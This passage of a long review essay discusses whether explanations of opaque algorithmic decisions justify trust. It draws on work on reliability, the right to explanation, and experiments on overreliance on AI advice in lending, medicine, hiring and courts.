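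Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency could replace this evidence. If a second program translates the black box into readable rules, the doctor has to believe that it describes the first correctly, and she can't follow the second program either. This is a good objection to tools such as LIME. It doesn't apply to a lender that decides by a short formula, which needs no second program, and it barely applies to counterfactuals, which are easy to check on the model itself. Durán and Jongsma later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

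Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies a doctor's belief in an algorithm's result but doesn't by itself justify acting on it. In another of their examples, an algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They add that questions about knowledge and questions about ethics aren't always easy to separate in medicine.

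Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence for trusting results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Fewer cancers between screenings would be better evidence that the extra detections included dangerous ones, because a higher detection rate can partly come from finding tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

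A woman has good reason to rely on this screening programme even if nobody can tell her how the software assessed her images. That reason applies only to radiologists working with the software, not to the software alone. Few deployers can offer comparable evidence. The researchers could follow both groups and count the cancers that screening had missed, whereas the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

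### When a good record misleads

A track record is evidence about future decisions only if future cases resemble past ones. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the standard method of establishing reliability. Developers run the model on n test cases with known answers and calculate its average error:

R = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, R is the proportion of mistakes. R reliably estimates the error rate in real use under conditions such as a large enough test set and new cases that follow the same distribution as the old ones. People can calculate R without understanding f, so opacity seems irrelevant to those who care only about reliability.

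The second condition often fails. A lender's records may come from years of steady employment. If the largest local employer then closes, an income of €2,800 no longer predicts repayment as well as it did. Reliability can also vary between places. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

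A model can also score well by learning a pattern that is useless or harmful for the decision it informs. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other people. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

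London replies that the network was right about who dies under current practice and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. The rule is sensible, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ. Caruana and colleagues preferred a more transparent model, even a less accurate one, because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and correct it.

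This argument supports giving explanations to engineers and doctors, who know enough to notice that the pattern is odd, much more than it supports giving them to the person affected. Huang and Grote also report a view that explanations work best as a sanity check, and that preparing the data better and automatically detecting unfamiliar cases prevent such failures more efficiently.

An average can hide failures even when nothing has changed. Suppose the lender's black box decides 96% of cases correctly among 9,500 salaried applicants and 60% among 500 self-employed ones. It gets 9,120 + 300 = 9,420 of the 10,000 decisions right, so the lender can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.2%. A self-employed applicant who relied on that figure would be badly misled. The lender could publish separate figures for each group, but it can't keep dividing the groups until it has a figure for a single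 applicant with her particular history.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about. This duty covers both what decision-makers find out and how they act. Grant and colleagues think that automated systems sometimes violate it, and that this is a strong objection to opaque systems. If they are right, a lender whose system performs well on average has still failed in its duty to any applicant whose case it never properly considered.

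### Whether people explain themselves any better

The alternative to an opaque model is often a person whose reasoning is also opaque. A loan officer may refuse an applicant because of a first impression, yet sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so hold machines to an unrealistic standard. They criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which opposed deploying any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

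In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

Psychological research gives the first premise some support. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. They think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque humans because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. But a model can be tested in ways a loan officer can't. A lender can run the same file through the model a thousand times, changing only the surname, and count the refusals. An officer would remember the file and might guess the purpose of the test.

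Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh want a higher standard of transparency for automated systems than for people, as the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) reports in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. Engineers can inspect and redesign a program far more easily than anyone can alter a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the program does. After Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people, investigators needed to know that the control system depended heavily on a single sensor, because engineers could fix that fault. Learning only that the system had treated the plane as climbing too steeply would not have been enough.

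The second premise is weaker. If people and machines are equally opaque, perhaps both should explain more. A faulty model can also do more harm than an officer whose prejudice affects the customers of one branch, because it can refuse similar applicants across a whole country.

Zerilli and colleagues still support some form of right to explanation, despite what the label "double standard" might suggest. They object to requiring details of a model's inner workings that would not help the person asking. Given their comparison, it is also fair to ask critics of black boxes who or what would decide instead and how well that alternative performs.

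### Rules people have to live under

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model built by a contractor, to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and couldn't find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses their case to argue that people are owed explanations, and her argument would apply even if the scores had been accurate.

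Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that alternatives would protect the interest less well, and that the cost is tolerable. The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", meaning people's ability to represent their own interests to those in power and to find their way through the rules. It has three parts, which the refused loan applicant could use as follows:

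- representation: she can argue that the lender shouldn't deduct as much as 80 points for one debt;
- agency: she can plan to pay off the debt before she applies again;
- accountability: she can show that the debt on file belongs to someone else.

She couldn't do any of these if the score were secret, even if it were accurate. Showing that a system is reliable therefore doesn't answer Vredenburgh's argument.

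Vredenburgh's right to explanation applies only to institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't reasonably avoid. These include private institutions that exercise unavoidable power or distribute goods that matter for justice, so a lender could qualify where people need credit to carry out their plans. The right would not cover a shop's music recommendations.

These institutions owe two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, and a causal explanation describes what people generally have to do to meet the rule. Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is a poor substitute for these explanations. Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer,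 recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh thinks they would need to know why the employer considered the test relevant to see what was wrong with it.

Cost is the hardest problem for Vredenburgh's argument. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, a detailed one may be impossible to understand, and tailoring one to every applicant would be expensive. She proposes requiring only high-level descriptions of the rules, with free experts to help people use them. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how much such a description can reveal. The system estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those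 when she was properly claiming benefits. Anyone who knew the rule could spot this error without seeing the code.

This works less well for a black box that follows no such rule. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and testing whether its outputs match the black box's. But Rudin argues that a simpler copy must be wrong in some cases, and Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful. An approximate rule may be enough to help someone plan her next application, but it is much less useful for disputing a decision.

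### Objections to a right to explanation

Taylor thinks opaque systems may be unable to supply the explanations that people have good reason to want. She argues that a good explanation identifies what made a difference to an event and suits the person asking. If a car has been stolen, an engineer may want to know how the window broke, while the thief's friend wants to know why he did it. People affected by automated decisions, like the friend, often want reasons, and an opaque system may have nothing to offer that counts as a reason.

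Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, observes that someone who asks why her credit card application failed wants a justification as well as a cause. He thinks the people using the system, rather than the AI, should be able to explain the decisions they base on it. The lender's managers can say why they set the threshold at 500. But if a black box has found a pattern across hundreds of inputs, nobody chose that pattern, and the managers' only reason for using it may be its track record of predicting repayment.

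Taylor recommends judging automated decision-making by its outcomes instead. This suits fairness, because discrimination can appear in overall results even when explanations of single decisions conceal it, as in the experiments on fooling LIME and SHAP. It does less to help an applicant plan, because she could know that the lender treats men and women equally and still not know what to change.

Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo object that laypeople can't make much use of the explanations. In Huang and Grote's summary, interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and most people can't be expected to have both. The objection is stronger against a table of Shapley values than against a counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan without the debt". Huang and Grote point to research suggesting that children learn between the ages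 of five and twelve to reason about how past events could have gone differently. Vredenburgh's free experts would partly answer the objection in harder cases, but someone would have to pay them.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject most versions of the right. They argue that an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what defenders of the right want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

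Their last point is open to doubt. The applicant doesn't know in advance whether hers is one of the rare cases, and the lender may have no incentive to find out. Most people who receive an explanation may never need it, just as most people never need a right of appeal. Whether to explain every decision depends on how much harm the rare cases involve and how much it costs the lender to explain the rest. Explaining a short formula costs almost nothing. The objection is much stronger for a black box, because the lender might spend a lot on explanations that are not faithful to the model.

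### When an explanation takes the place of trust

If trust means depending on someone without checking everything, a full explanation can make trust unnecessary. A loan applicant who has the scoring formula can work out her own score, so she doesn't have to trust the lender's arithmetic. People need trust where they have no such proof. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), noting that nobody has to take it on trust that 5 × 11 = 55.

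In practice the applicant's proof is incomplete, because she still has to trust that the lender sent her the formula it uses and applies the same threshold to everyone. If the score comes from a black box, she has to take more on trust, including the tool that produced the explanation. She is then trusting whoever explains the score instead of the score itself. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can produce misplaced confidence, which is worse than leaving her uncertain.

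O'Neill also doubted that transparency restores trust. She argued that it removes secrecy, but that deception damages trust more, and an organisation can publish a great deal while misleading its readers. Large amounts of unsorted information may only confuse people, and those who know their words will be published may write more evasively. O'Neill wanted people to place trust intelligently, which requires claims they can assess and some way of telling whether the source is honest. By that standard, a lender that sends every applicant forty pages about its model gives them little help, and a short letter with a telephone number for someone who can answer questions could help them more.

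In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) base a right to explanation on trust. This is compatible with the view that checking a decision replaces trust in it, because checking one decision can support trust in many others. Suppose a lender falsifies 5% of its explanations, and 60 applicants each check one at random. The chance that at least one of them checks a false explanation is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If they would recognise it and could make it public, thousands of other applicants have a reason to trust explanations they never check. They would not have this reason if the lender offered no explanations.

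Huang and Grote describe a similar division of labour for establishing that a model is reliable. Experts test and monitor the model, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so properly, much as people rely on scientific results they couldn't reproduce. This arrangement still depends on trust, which people place in the experts and the institutions that supervise them.

### Trusting a decision, a system or an institution

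Mattioli and Pelillo think three relationships of trust matter when medicine uses AI: patients need to trust doctors to interpret AI outputs responsibly, doctors need to trust the tools, and institutions need to trust that they can adopt the tools without lowering their standards. Arguments about explanation apply to different relationships, and many disputes arise when someone uses an argument about one relationship to settle a question about another.

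| Argument | One decision | The system | The institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested reliability | gives only the odds that it is right | supports trust for the tasks and settings tested | supports trust if it keeps testing |
| Double standard | does not show that it is right | does not show that it is good enough | bears on the choice between people and software |
| Self-advocacy | gives the person a way to question it | says little about accuracy | makes its power more legitimate |
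| Duty of consideration | requires attention to this person's case | counts against opaque systems | requires it to organise such attention |
| Judging by outcomes | leaves the reasons unknown | can reveal errors and unfairness | shows the effects of its policy |

The mammography trial gives women a reason to trust a method of screening. It can't show that a particular woman's result is correct, but she mainly wants the method most likely to find a cancer, which is what the trial addresses. She can reasonably rely on the programme without an explanation of the software. In the loan case, the lender's good record gives its shareholders a reason to rely on the model, and may even make it more likely that the applicant was rightly refused. But it doesn't show her which rule she failed to meet or whether the lender used the correct file.

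A further argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, applies to institutions with power over people. Taylor describes the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that those who authorise power must be able to tell whether someone is using it legitimately and with proper authority. A citizen could learn this about a welfare agency without an explanation of her own case, for example from published rules and an independent inspection. An agency could also explain her case perfectly while applying a rule it had no authority to make.

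Trust in an institution doesn't have to match trust in each of its decisions. A loan applicant might reasonably trust a lender because it has corrected its mistakes in the past, and still believe that it made one in her case.

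## Do explanations make people trust AI, and rely on it wisely?

Companies and public agencies often explain an AI system because they hope people will trust it more. On average people do, but only slightly. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. Squaring 0.196 shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes with explainability.

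The studies disagree a good deal. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or roughly from 0.01 to 0.38. Explainability is therefore clearly correlated with higher trust in some settings and almost unrelated to it in others. Atf and Lewis call the overall correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak on the scale they quote, where moderate starts at 0.3.

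Most of these studies measured stated trust, which is what people report in a questionnaire. A correlation also can't show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already like a system may find its explanations clearer. Sometimes the explanation hardly affects trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a company, had built it. This fits the view of Purves and colleagues that people should direct their trust at the institution.

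### A large effect in a very small study

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports a much bigger effect. Participants played a loan-approval game with two AI systems, one right about 90% of the time and the other about 65%. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 in the group that got no explanations, 3.51 in the group that saw which facts mattered most, 3.87 in the group that got a fuller explanation in context, and 4.22 in the group that could question the system interactively.

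But the experiment had only 15 participants, so each group had about four. With four people in each, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between 2.98 and 4.22 would run from about 0.1 to 2.4 points. Sunny writes that the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but detecting them across four groups normally takes well over a hundred people. The difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, whereas the average correlation in Atf and Lewis's analysis corresponds to about 0.4. A significant effect in such a small study is usually an overestimate, because an effect of realistic size would not have reached significance.

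The results are also all ratings, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The game's software logged every decision, but Sunny doesn't report whether people approved the right loans. Participants were more willing to accept the less accurate system when they could follow its reasoning or challenge it, and they often treated understandable decisions as fair ones. Lenders might welcome this finding, but applicants wrongly refused by the less accurate system would not.

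*It seems smart but it acts stupid* gives a more encouraging result. Participants estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model, and some of them also got human-like explanations. The explanations didn't generally affect trust, but they raised it for the accurate model. Explanations are supposed to raise trust only when the model deserves it, and a study can detect this only if it includes a model that doesn't deserve trust.

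### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only on cases with known answers, because they need to know when the system was right. The clearest design records a person's judgment before and after they see the advice. Suppose the loan officer judges 100 old files, then sees the model's answer on each and can revise his own. He initially gets 70 right, the model gets 80 right, and they disagree on 30. Without explanations, he switches to the model's answer in 60% of the disagreements. After the lender adds explanations, he switches in 80%.

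| Before the advice | Files | Right at the end, without explanations | Right at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Officer wrong, model right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Officer right, model wrong | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 78 |

His total rises from 76 to 78, but the explanations haven't improved his judgement, because he is still as likely to follow bad advice as good. A researcher who looked only at the total might miss this. He gains only because the model is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If he had been right in 20 and the model in 10, the same change in his behaviour would have lowered his total from 74 to 72.

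Calculating two rates is more informative. The first is how often he switches when he was wrong and the model was right, which rises from 60% to 80%. The second is how often he keeps his own answer when he was right and the model was wrong, which falls from 40% to 20%. An explanation clearly improves reliance if it raises one of these rates without lowering the other. If one rises and the other falls, as here, he may just be deferring to the model more often.

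For numerical judgements, researchers often measure the difference between the system's number and the person's. A small difference can be good or bad, depending on whether the system's number is accurate.

### When the explained advice is wrong

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) used this distance in an online experiment with 218 people, about 40% of whom said they had experience as recruiters. Participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts about the applicant, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

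The charts should have made the errors easier to spot. For one applicant, the chart showed the final grade and English skills as weaknesses, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Participants did notice that something was wrong with the low scores. On a 100-point scale, their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by an average of 27 points, and from the accurate ones by 15. They also trusted the algorithm less when it was wrong, rating their trust at 2.53 out of 5, compared with 2.97 when it was accurate.

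But the charts didn't help people notice inaccurate scores. When the scores were inaccurate, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong number, and the correlation in the published results implies a difference of about three points. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference to people's ratings. Stated trust was nearly the same with and without charts, so asking people about their trust would not have revealed this effect. The charts did make people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without charts).

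Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help people detect errors, but they found the opposite in an exploratory analysis they ran afterwards. (They report a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.007.) The "true" suitability of each applicant was also only the average opinion of six graduate students. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these charts didn't help, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

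People also moved away from the accurate scores, so they did worse than they might have. Explanations did not correct this. When an organisation relies on staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes, the staff are likely to introduce some of their own.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI system's advice. About half also saw a SHAP explanation, which showed how much each fact about the car contributed to the system's output. The system was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs until it was right for only half of the cars. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate.

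Matschak and colleagues think explanations can both help and harm, and they used a statistical model to separate the two effects. Other things being equal, people who found the system transparent made fewer wrong switches, with a coefficient of −0.255. But those people also tended to think the system more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes went with more wrong switches, adding 0.211 and 0.217. The sum is

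−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

so the people who found the system more transparent made more wrong switches overall. The part about responsibility is plausible. A loan officer who thinks of a refusal as the model's decision has less reason to check it than one who expects to defend it himself.

The researchers controlled who saw explanations but not who found the system transparent or competent, so other differences between people may explain the links these coefficients measure. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of only 0.105 with wrong switches and 0.039 with right ones, and with 200 people, both figures could easily be due to chance. The experiment offers a believable account of how explanations might mislead people, but it doesn't show that these ones did.

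Participants' impression that the system was transparent correlated at 0.774 with their trust in its competence, whereas actually seeing an explanation correlated at 0.097. A researcher who measured explainability by surveying people about how clear a system seemed would therefore find a strong link with trust, even if the explanations did very little.

### Earlier warnings

Several years earlier, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had found similar problems in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 people predicted New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants could see its formula. As expected, people who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People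 who could see inside the model were also worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

This result complicates Rudin's argument that people should use interpretable models for important decisions. The explanation in this experiment was the model itself, so it was completely faithful, yet people still missed the errors. Rudin's other arguments still hold, since an engineer with time to study a formula can find faults in it. But showing the formula to a busy loan officer may not make him better at catching its mistakes.

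Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI system was better than the people using it. People can then improve simply by deferring more to the system, like the loan officer whose total rose from 76 to 78. The researchers therefore chose two tasks at which people and the system were about equally good, judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. One of the researchers, Ribeiro, co-invented the explanation tool LIME, so the finding can't be attributed to hostility towards such tools.

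Doctors are a harder test because they know the subject and are used to questioning evidence. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal JAMA, reports an experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In it, 457 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

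Clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right without AI. The other figures are changes from that level, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI. Highlighting parts of an X-ray is also a poor way to reveal a bias about age. A plainer explanation, such as "this patient's age raised the estimate most", might have done better.

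### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think people decide, more or less sensibly, whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading, and disagree that people are bound to defer to a machine that explains itself. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people skip it and accept the answer.

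A simplified version of this reasoning is that someone will check an output if

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the person's loss if a mistake goes unnoticed, and c is the effort of a check that would catch it. Suppose the loan officer expects 5% of scores to be wrong, and each mistake he misses adds two hours to his work later. A check is worth 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes to him. An explanation that shortens the check from ten minutes to two will change his behaviour, but one that shortens it from thirty to ten won't. The lender could also make him more careful by raising L, for example by reviewing his mistakes with him.

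Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their view in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. A maze suits the purpose because checking a proposed route is much faster than finding one. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. In a hard maze, an explanation that was easy to check made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking easy enough.

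This accounts for much of the evidence, though not quite all. The SHAP explanations for car prices showed people how much a fact such as a car's age had counted, but most people have no quick way of knowing how much it should have counted. The same was true of the apartment formula. The hiring experiment fits less well, because the CV was on the same page as the chart and a participant could have compared them in under a minute. But participants spent about 13 minutes on the whole study, including the questionnaires, so perhaps even a minute per applicant seemed too long.

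The useful part of an explanation for the loan officer is likely to be a claim he can look up. If he is told that the model counted one unpaid debt, he can check the credit file and may find that the debt belongs to someone else. But he has nowhere to look up a claim that the debt lowered the score by 80 points, and he is unlikely to know whether that number is right.

An organisation can also require people to think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of doing this, such as asking people for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose among the designs by user preference would probably have picked one of the less effective ones.

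### When the decision is about you

The people in these experiments mostly played the part of the loan officer. Applicants, patients and litigants receive a decision rather than advice they can follow or overrule. The closest they can come to overruling the system is to complain or appeal.

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes research by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

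| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The researchers say explanations raised trust by making the process seem fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship. Someone who has lost a case may reasonably value being treated as a person the court owes an explanation, even if the explanation changes nothing. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation also rests on more than accuracy.

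The drop in the intention to appeal is less clearly a good thing. A general explanation of how the AI works gives a person no information about whether it got her case right, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points. Explaining the actual recommendation reduced it only slightly more, by 0.93 points. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on information that could help a person decide whether she had grounds to appeal.

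Whether fewer appeals would be good depends on whether the rulings are right. Discouraging people with hopeless cases would save time and money, but if the explanations equally discouraged people who had suffered an injustice, errors would go uncorrected. The published averages are compatible with either possibility, and the press release describes no version of the experiment in which the ruling was wrong.

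People also trust AI systems more when the decisions favour them. Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, reports an online experiment with 929 people about AI systems that allocate resources. The experiment varied how transparent the system was and whether the outcome was favourable. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust, perceived fairness, acceptance and willingness to use the system. A lender could therefore raise its trust ratings by approving more loans, including ones that borrowers couldn't repay.

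All of these people were imagining the decision or taking part in a test. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) looked for evaluations of AI in the UK justice system and found none that examined how an AI-assisted process affected people whose own cases had gone through it. A real litigant has more at stake, may have a lawyer, and knows facts about her case that no researcher supplied. She might read an explanation more critically than someone filling in a survey, or be too upset to read it at all.

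### Why higher trust is not enough

Explanations could succeed without changing average trust, if they made people trust good systems more and bad systems less. Average trust might also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decisions. For example, in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 7,651 participants, who considered an algorithm's decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. A court could therefore improve its fairness ratings by adding a judge who barely reviews the recommendation, which would do little to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

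Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust suggests a better test for the court study. Researchers could give some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with a mistake that an attentive reader could find, such as a wrong date or somebody else's criminal record. They could then compare how explanations changed each group's intention to appeal. A good explanation would make people with sound rulings less inclined to appeal, and people with faulty rulings more inclined, or at least no less inclined, to do so.

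The lender could do much the same with its refusal letters. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a review always corrects a wrong refusal. If the lender gives no explanation, 30% of both the rightly and the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, so it handles 300 requests and corrects 30 mistakes. If it instead reassures applicants that its model is advanced and carefully tested, only 20% of each group ask. The lender then handles 200 requests and corrects 20 mistakes, and its customers probably report more trust.

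A different letter names the unpaid debt and gives the date it appeared on file. Most people who recognise the debt don't ask for a review, but many who don't recognise it do. If 15% of the people rightly refused and 60% of those wrongly refused now ask, the lender handles 135 + 60 = 195 requests, slightly fewer than with the reassuring letter, and corrects three times as many mistakes. Both letters could easily score the same in a survey of average trust.

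## What does an explanation demand of the data?

If a refusal letter names an unpaid debt, the applicant can check whether she owes it. Suppose the debt belongs to another woman with the same name, and it ended up in the applicant's file because the credit bureau matched records by name alone. The applicant has no unpaid debts, so her correct score is 200 + 280 − 0 + 30 = 510, and the lender should have approved the loan.

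The explanation "your unpaid debt" was still faithful to the formula, which did subtract 80 points for a debt. Someone can find the error only by comparing the file with the person's actual debts.

Correcting the record changes the explanation as well as the score. The lender's average applicant has 0.25 unpaid debts, and relative to that average, the false debt accounted for 60 of the 90 missing points. Once it is removed, her lack of debts earns her 20 points more than average, and the gap shrinks to −20 + 20 − 10 = −10. Her debt record, supposedly the main reason for refusing her, is now the only factor in her favour. The counterfactual "You would have got the loan without the debt" is true of the formula, but following it as advice would mean paying someone else's debt.

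An outdated record can do the same damage. If she paid off a real debt in March and the lender used February's file, the letter would recommend something she has already done. Missing values are harder to notice, because software usually has to fill the gap with some value. If the lender's program writes 0 whenever the bureau fails to reply, an applicant with three unpaid debts gains 240 points. If anyone asked why he was approved, the lender would answer that he had no debts.

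### Faults in the old loans

The applicant could recognise an error in her own file, but she has no way to spot one in the several thousand old loans used to set the weights. An error in those loans would also affect her score.

Some of these faults are wrong labels, meaning errors in the recorded outcomes. Suppose the lender's old software marked loans repaid early as "closed", and a newer program treated "closed" as a default. The model would penalise whatever early repayers have in common, perhaps high incomes. An explanation faithful to the model would show a well-paid applicant that her income counted against her.

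Other faults come from who is in the records. Suppose a cautious manager used to lend to people with unpaid debts only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and nearly all of these borrowers repaid. If the data include the debts and repayments but not the guarantees, a training program might give debts a positive weight. Every record would be accurate, but the sample would not represent the people who now apply. Lenders can't easily avoid this problem because they usually observe repayment only on the loans they made, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*.

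*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used data from an online tutoring platform to predict whether students would answer the next question correctly. One dataset recorded a question once for every skill the question tested, with the same result each time, so only 283,105 of its 459,208 rows were distinct. The duplicates caused a problem because one of the model's inputs was the student's success on the ten most recent questions. When a row was a copy, this input already contained the answer that the model was supposed to predict.

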